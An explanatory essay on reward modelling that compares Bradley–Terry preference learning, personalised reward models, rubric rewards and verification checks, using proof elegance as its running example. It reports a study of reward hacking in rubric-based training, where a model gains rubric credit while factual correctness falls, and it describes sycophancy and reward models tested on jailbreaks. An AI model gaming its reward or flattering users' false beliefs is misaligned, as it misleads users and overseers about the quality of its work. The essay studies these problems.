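A Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by averaging how often people prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

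For example, suppose 60% of judges rank three proofs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The shares who prefer each proof are:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B. If the data had included only A and B, the model would have ranked A first. B may be a fair compromise, since no judge ranks it last, but the developer didn't choose that compromise and may not know about it.

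The rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% pretend to like C more than B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%. A stays at 60% and wins.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for each low-income user and −1 for each of the others, whose time it wastes. If 20% of users have low incomes, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the fitted difference is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

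Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. So the developer has to find out who the users are, or how much the answer matters to them.

### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, as the diffusion models of Wang and colleagues do. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which instructions each judge had followed. In one version of their method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness labels and 77% with only the harmlessness labels, but 53% with both combined. A developer could infer from this drop that the reward model lacked information that had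 affected the judges' choices.

They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A model that gives each answer a range of scores did no better when they used the average (32.1%). When they used a score from the bottom 1% of the range instead, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This caution makes sense for harm, but with proofs it would favour the ones that nobody dislikes much, which may not be anyone's favourites.

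Personalised reward models score an answer for a particular person or group, so they suit elegance well. Oprea and Bâra describe them as a response to evidence that preferences differ between people and contexts. But one person supplies little data. If Nadia compares 20 pairs and picks the proof with a single surprising idea 12 times, the estimate is again +0.41, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.3. A practical system would therefore have to also use data from people who seem similar to her.

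Personalisation is also risky if the labels mix taste with fact. A model can serve Nadia by learning that she likes short proofs, but it becomes sycophantic if it also learns which false theorems she believes and supplies proofs of them. Its developer would need to separate her tastes from her factual beliefs before training a model on her choices.

Developers can also decide openly how to combine preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of asking users if they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but it might be right to let the copyright holders veto the model. When judges label content as harmful, a developer might give more weight to the people it would harm, partly because they probably know more about its effects. With the three proofs, a developer who wants the majority's favourite should choose A, and one who wants nobody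 to get their last choice should choose B.

### Choices as evidence of taste

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people who understand the options often don't choose what they prefer, contrary to what we have assumed so far. People rely on habit and rules of thumb because thinking takes time, and the way a question is worded can change their answers. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic errors don't. If most judges favour whichever answer opens well, a bias Lambert also mentions, the reward model will learn to favour good openings.

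The paper also argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which their choices don't record. Nadia may choose Kelly's proof because it rests on one idea, while someone else chooses it because it is short. They give identical labels but might disagree about the next proof. Oprea and Bâra make a similar point about judges who weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but report only which answer they chose.

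Sometimes a person has no preference to report. She may find one proof deeper and another clearer and be unable to say that either is better overall. This differs from finding them equally good. If they were equal, correcting a small blemish in the first should make her prefer it, but she may still be unable to choose. A forced choice doesn't record this difference, and the reward model treats a 50–50 split as a tie in quality.

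*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that the labels in RLHF often aren't preferences in the ordinary sense. Developers ask paid judges how well an answer follows the instructions or how harmless it is, not which answer they would like for themselves. A judge can misapply such a standard, just as a teacher can be wrong about which proof her students will find elegant. The paper concludes that the judges' choices are information about the standard and shouldn't themselves be the target. It still accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people know roughly how to trade comfort against time.

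The main defence of preference data is that nothing else captures taste as well on a large scale. Lambert says that nobody can write a precise function for what people want from a model's answers, and that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Asking people for their reasons isn't obviously better, because in Sa's research people's judgements of beauty seemed more consistent than their explanations.

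This defence works well for elegance, where a person's considered reaction is close to what we want to know. It is much weaker for validity, and it doesn't show that the choices developers now collect are good evidence of taste. Wen and colleagues note that public votes often come from anonymous users who spend as little as a minute on each vote. A mathematician who spends an hour with two proofs gives fairly good evidence of one person's taste, while sixty visitors who spend a minute each give much weaker evidence about the tastes of sixty people.

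## Choosing a method when quality is partly checkable and partly a matter of taste

A textbook editor choosing a proof wants it to be valid and wants students to enjoy it. Most judgements of quality mix something checkable with a matter of taste. The editor can check validity with a proof assistant and survey students about what they enjoy, but she still has to decide which method to use for each part of quality and how to combine the results.

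### What programs check, rubrics state and models learn

Spangher and colleagues measured how much of people's preferences each kind of method can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from mathematics, programming, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They used 317 million judgements that people had already made, rather than paying people to compare the texts. Some came from gatekeepers who accept or reject work, some from experts who pick the best of a pool, and others from votes by the public. But about 219 million of the judgements are reactions to news outlets' tweets, and only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes.

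From this data they built 42 prediction tasks, such as guessing which answer to a question the asker accepted. They compared three ways of predicting the result:

- programs, which can count words or run a piece of code's tests
- programs plus stated criteria, such as "compares to appropriate baselines", which a language model scores
- a full model, which is a language model trained on the texts and people's choices, usually with the criteria scores as extra information

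They scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen accepted answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unaccepted one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

For example, the stated criteria predicted upvotes for short stories on Reddit with an AUC of 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Guessing gives 0.5, so the criteria improved on guessing by 0.165 and the full model by 0.292. The criteria therefore captured about 57% (0.165/0.292) of what the full model could predict. Spangher and colleagues call the predictable part "shared preference". It doesn't cover all of anyone's preference, since even the full model ranks about a fifth of the pairs wrongly.

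Programs captured between 13% and 80% of shared preference, depending on the domain. Adding stated criteria helped in every domain but still left 34–39% uncaptured in fiction and academic peer review. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the shared preference in joke upvotes, so taste in jokes was easier to put into words than the researchers had expected. In general, the criteria captured more of experts' choices for prizes and lists than of crowds' votes.

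There is good evidence that more criteria of the same kind wouldn't help much. The researchers used four methods to generate criteria and estimated how much they had missed from how often the last round still produced something new. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.668. But no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a language model did all the scoring. When two people read texts that scored high with the full model but not with the criteria, they could often name what the texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Naming these qualities narrowed the gap between the full model and the criteria by at most 0.025. So part of the "unstated" preference may be something people can say but a language model can't reliably detect.

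Spangher and colleagues are careful not to claim that the gap is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, give another reason for caution. They found a similar gap in the choices of AI judges, so a gap of this kind can appear without any human community or its traditions. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer and extracted 32 features at a time from the remaining pairs of responses. With the method that produced the most describable features, 18 of the 32 could be put into words, and all 32 together predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained on the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 had a description that worked.

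Dividing preferences into checkable, stated and unstated is also different from separating validity from elegance. A program can count the lines in a proof, but whether short proofs are better depends on preference. An experienced referee may suspect that a lemma is false before she can say why, and whether it is false doesn't depend on what she likes. So the unstated part of a judgement may contain understanding as well as taste.

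### Why correctness barely predicts acceptance

In mathematics, the stated criteria missed 8–26% of shared preference, depending on the task. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, programs that checked correctness predicted which answers were accepted with an AUC of at most 0.55, compared with 0.65–0.66 for the stated criteria.

People who ask mathematical questions may still care whether the answers are right. Suppose 95% of accepted answers are correct and so are 85% of the others. Even a perfect checker would then have an AUC of only 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.85)/2 = 0.55, because most pairs would contain two correct answers and it couldn't separate them. Correctness matters more when exactly one answer is correct. In those cases, Jung and colleagues' users chose the correct answer 74% of the time.

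The checkers also provided a much weaker test than running a formal proof through Lean. They were programs, written by a language model, that looked for signs such as correct formulas in ordinary mathematical prose. Two of the three strongest stated criteria were about validity, namely whether every inference was warranted and whether the steps were airtight. Only the third, a "brief, inevitable, clear argument", resembles Hardy's marks of beauty. So the stated criteria may have done better partly because a language model that reads an answer can judge its correctness better than those programs could.

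Acceptance can also depend on things other than correctness and taste. The person who asked a question decides which answer to accept, and may choose an early one before a better one arrives. Across 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the earlier answer had the higher score 67% of the time. Of 985 rejected contributions in a sample from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, 504 were closed without review, often because they conflicted with other code or were unfinished. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove such effects by balancing the data and dropping the unreviewed rejections. A reward model trained on the raw decisions would learn about timing and unfinished work as well as mathematics.

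Another of their tasks shows why it helps to check correctness first. The task was to predict which solutions from a competition mathematics forum used the same approach as a reference solution. A model based on the words in each post had an AUC of 0.73 on the whole collection, but only 0.59 among solutions whose final answers matched the official ones. Much of the model's apparent ability to recognise an approach came from separating complete solutions from fragments and wrong answers.

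### Rewards from written criteria

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each response the reward

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a common pitfall counts for 0.9. If the only criterion is whether the answer matches a known one, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

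For each medical or scientific question, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. The researchers then trained a small model with several kinds of reward. The best kind came from a judge model that read all the criteria and gave one overall rating, without using the formula. Compared with rewards from a judge that had no rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

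The reference answers seem to have mattered about as much as the rubrics. On a held-out part of HealthBench, training with a plain rating scored 23.9%, and letting the judge see a reference answer raised that to 31.7%. Rubrics scored 32.0% when written without reference answers and 35.9% when written with them. So a rubric helps more when its writer already has a good answer.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation, and later work found that this model is easy to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models check each criterion the judge had newly credited. All three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% by the end. Typically, the judge credited a criterion with two requirements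 when the response met only one. With a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Some of the earlier gains on HealthBench might therefore be illusory, but the gain on the multiple-choice test is harder to dismiss because that test has fixed answers.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three strong models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, since it is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could be wrong or padded. No people took part in these comparisons, but the same models judged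 with and without the rubric, so differences in the judges' capability can't explain the reversal.

Developers can also combine rubrics with independent checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone.

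Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, keep the goals separate for longer by giving the model one shared core and a different output layer for each goal, such as accurate mathematics or engaging teaching. Each layer learns from its own comparisons, and the user can change the weights of the layers when generating an answer. Generating several possible next steps and keeping the best-scoring one helped most where a check was available, while training on several goals helped more where the reward was subjective. This makes sense if subjective scores are noisier, because the step with the highest score will often be one that was overrated.

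Adjustable weights are a good way to handle taste, since Nadia and Tom can each set their own. They are less suitable for validity, because a student who turns down the weight on accuracy to get a livelier explanation probably doesn't want a false one.

### Replacing taste with a rule

If we train a reward model to learn correctness from votes, we treat f(x) as if it depended on people's preferences, θ. We make the opposite mistake if we replace taste with a fixed rule, which treats g(x, θ) as if it didn't depend on θ. For example, someone might notice that mathematicians often like short proofs and decide to measure elegance by length.

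Suppose a group of readers gives a 40-line proof 5 out of 10, a 25-line version 7 and a 15-line version 9. The rule "shorter is more elegant" ranks all three correctly. But if a developer rewards a model for writing shorter proofs, it may produce a 5-line version that leaves out the main idea, and the readers may give that 3. The rule worked on the first three proofs because the shorter versions cut clutter and kept the ideas. But a model rewarded only for brevity gains as much from cutting ideas as from cutting clutter. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

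Even if nobody tried to exploit the rule, it would still give the wrong ranking for readers who like to see a proof's motivation explained. Adding rules helps only as far as they capture those readers' tastes.

Spangher and colleagues report a related problem with stated criteria in general. On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the full model picked the accepted answer from a group 6.7 percentage points more often than ranking by the criteria did. For citations of academic papers, the difference was 17.1 points. They then had language models write several responses to each prompt, added some human ones, and ranked them all by both methods. The full model's top-ranked response averaged about the 70th percentile in the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked response averaged only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. They conclude that emphasising stated criteria loses some of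 the unstated preference, while the reverse doesn't happen.

For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a more distinctive voice. Each story came about tenth of 22 in the other ranking.

This is weaker evidence than the results on real choices. Nobody recorded which of these responses people preferred, so both rankings could be poor. The full model also had access to most of what the criteria measure, so the responses it ranked highest would tend to meet them. The criteria didn't cover whatever else the model had learned, so some asymmetry was likely. Spangher and colleagues also didn't train a model on either ranking, so they haven't shown how much unstated preference such training would lose.

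Fixed rules still have their uses. Authors can check a ten-page limit before they submit a paper, and an editor can't make exceptions for her friends as easily as she could favor them when judging by taste. If the journal is mainly concerned about printing costs, page count matters directly. But it is a mistake to keep treating it as a measure of elegance.

### Four questions

Anyone choosing between verification and preference learning can start with four questions. These work best when asked about one part of quality at a time, because different parts of a single object's quality may need different methods.

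1. Would the right answer change if people's preferences changed? If not, their liking can't be the standard, even if it is the only evidence available.
2. Can the judge follow the object unaided? If she can't, she needs a checker, an explanation or a more expert judge. This applies to taste as well as to validity.
3. Is there an independent check, and how much does it cover?
4. Whose preferences count? Data about what people like can't settle this, so someone has to decide it before collecting the data.

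Here are the answers for five cases:

| Case | Changes with preferences? | Can the judge follow it? | Independent check | Whose preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised lemma | No | Often not | Proof assistant | Nobody's |
| Informal proof | No, once the logic and level of detail are fixed | Experts usually can | Partial | Nobody's, except about detail |
| Two valid proofs for a textbook | Yes | Students can, after studying both | None for elegance | The students' |
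| "Important" side effect | Partly | Patients need help with the medicine | Trials, for what the drug does | The patient's |
| Research plan | Partly | Only specialists can | For some parts | The funder's and those of people it affects |

The formalised lemma is the easiest case. A proof assistant checks the proof, and a person who knows the subject compares the formal statement with the intended one. Asking a hundred people whether the lemma looks right would add nothing to the check. Whether the lemma belongs in a library is a separate question, on which the maintainers' preferences count.

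For an informal proof, the editor can ask experts to examine the steps that look doubtful, or have someone translate the proof into Lean and check that the translation follows the same argument. If neither is possible, a learned score may help her decide which proofs to check first. A high score doesn't establish that a proof is correct, so it is better to record the proof as unchecked than to accept it because it is probably elegant.

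Once the editor knows that two proofs are valid, she can ask students who have studied both which they prefer. But students might not learn more from the more popular proof. Which proof teaches the theorem better is a separate, factual question, and she can investigate it by giving each proof to half the class and setting everyone the same test.

Judging which outcome is more important takes evidence about both facts and preferences. Suppose one drug gives 10% of patients a slight tremor, and another that works equally well gives 30% of them a dry mouth. Clinical trials can establish those rates. A violinist might say that a tremor would be nine times as bad for her as a dry mouth. If a dry mouth counts as 1, her expected burden is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from the first drug and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from the second, so the second is better for her. For someone who accepts the same trial results but minds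 a tremor only twice as much as a dry mouth, the burdens are 0.2 and 0.3, so the first drug is better. A patient who has never had a tremor may misjudge how much she would mind it, so she might want to talk to people who have one.

A research plan is the hardest of the five. A statistician can calculate whether 20 patients are enough to detect the expected effect, and a literature search can show whether someone has already done the experiment. Whether the plan will work is also a matter of fact, but nobody can check it until the results come in, so the funder has to rely on specialists' forecasts. The value of the results depends on what the funder and the people affected want.

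A rubric would probably leave out much of what specialists think about such a plan. In the peer-review data, stated criteria captured only 61% of the shared preference in decisions to accept papers. The rest might reflect fashion or a good instinct for which work will succeed. A funder could try to find out by supporting some plans that reviewers rated above their rubric scores and some that they rated below, then comparing the results.

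### A gate or a weighted sum

After each part is judged, someone has to combine the scores. A weighted sum adds them up, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. A gate requires the object to pass one test before any other score counts.

Suppose a rubric for proofs uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights. Validity is rated essential and has a weight of 1.0. Three style criteria are rated important and have a weight of 0.7 each: resting on a single idea, avoiding clutter and using a method that transfers. A valid proof that meets only one style criterion scores 1.7 out of 3.1, or about 0.55. An invalid proof that meets all three scores 2.1 out of 3.1, or about 0.68, so it ranks higher even though validity has the largest weight.

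The editor could prevent this by giving validity a weight of more than 2.1, so that it outweighs all the style criteria combined. But she would have to raise that weight again whenever somebody added another style criterion. A gate is simpler. It gives an invalid proof 0 and a valid one 1 plus its style score. The clumsy valid proof then gets 1 + 0.7/2.1 ≈ 1.33, the invalid one gets 0, and style matters only among valid proofs. The 1 ensures that a valid proof with a style score of 0 still beats an invalid one.

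*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this form to train models that compare two responses and explain their choice. A properly formatted answer earns 0 if the model's choice differs from the human's. If they match, it earns 1, plus a bonus if the explanation makes the same main points as the human's. The bonus is useful because a model can choose correctly by guessing, and the researchers found that 20–30% of leading models' correct choices came with flawed explanations. Models trained with the bonus made better choices than those trained without it. However, this gate tests agreement with a person's choice, so if that person preferred a polished wrong answer, it would reward the model for choosing the same one.

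Choosing the most elegant proof that passes a checker makes the checker's errors more harmful. Suppose a checker accepts every valid proof and 5% of invalid ones, and its errors are independent. If a model produces 40 invalid proofs that are all more elegant than its valid ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and in that case the chosen proof will be invalid. Generating more proofs makes this more likely, so it is worth running a second, different check on the chosen proof.

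A strict gate also gives a model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. A weighted sum would reward the more elegant failures, which would mostly teach the model to write elegant invalid proofs. Partial credit for progress towards validity is better, and Rajaee and colleagues gave it by having Lean check single steps.

Weighted sums suit qualities that people are willing to trade off. A funder may accept a slightly smaller study if it costs half as much, and a patient may accept a dry mouth for a drug that works better. A decision can also use both methods. The patient might rule out any drug with a serious risk of death and then weigh the milder effects of the rest.

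Whether a failure should rule something out depends on what it will be used for. A textbook shouldn't present an invalid proof as a proof, but a researcher looking for ideas might learn more from an invalid proof than from a dull valid one. Heawood, for example, used the method in Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem to prove that five colours are enough for any map.
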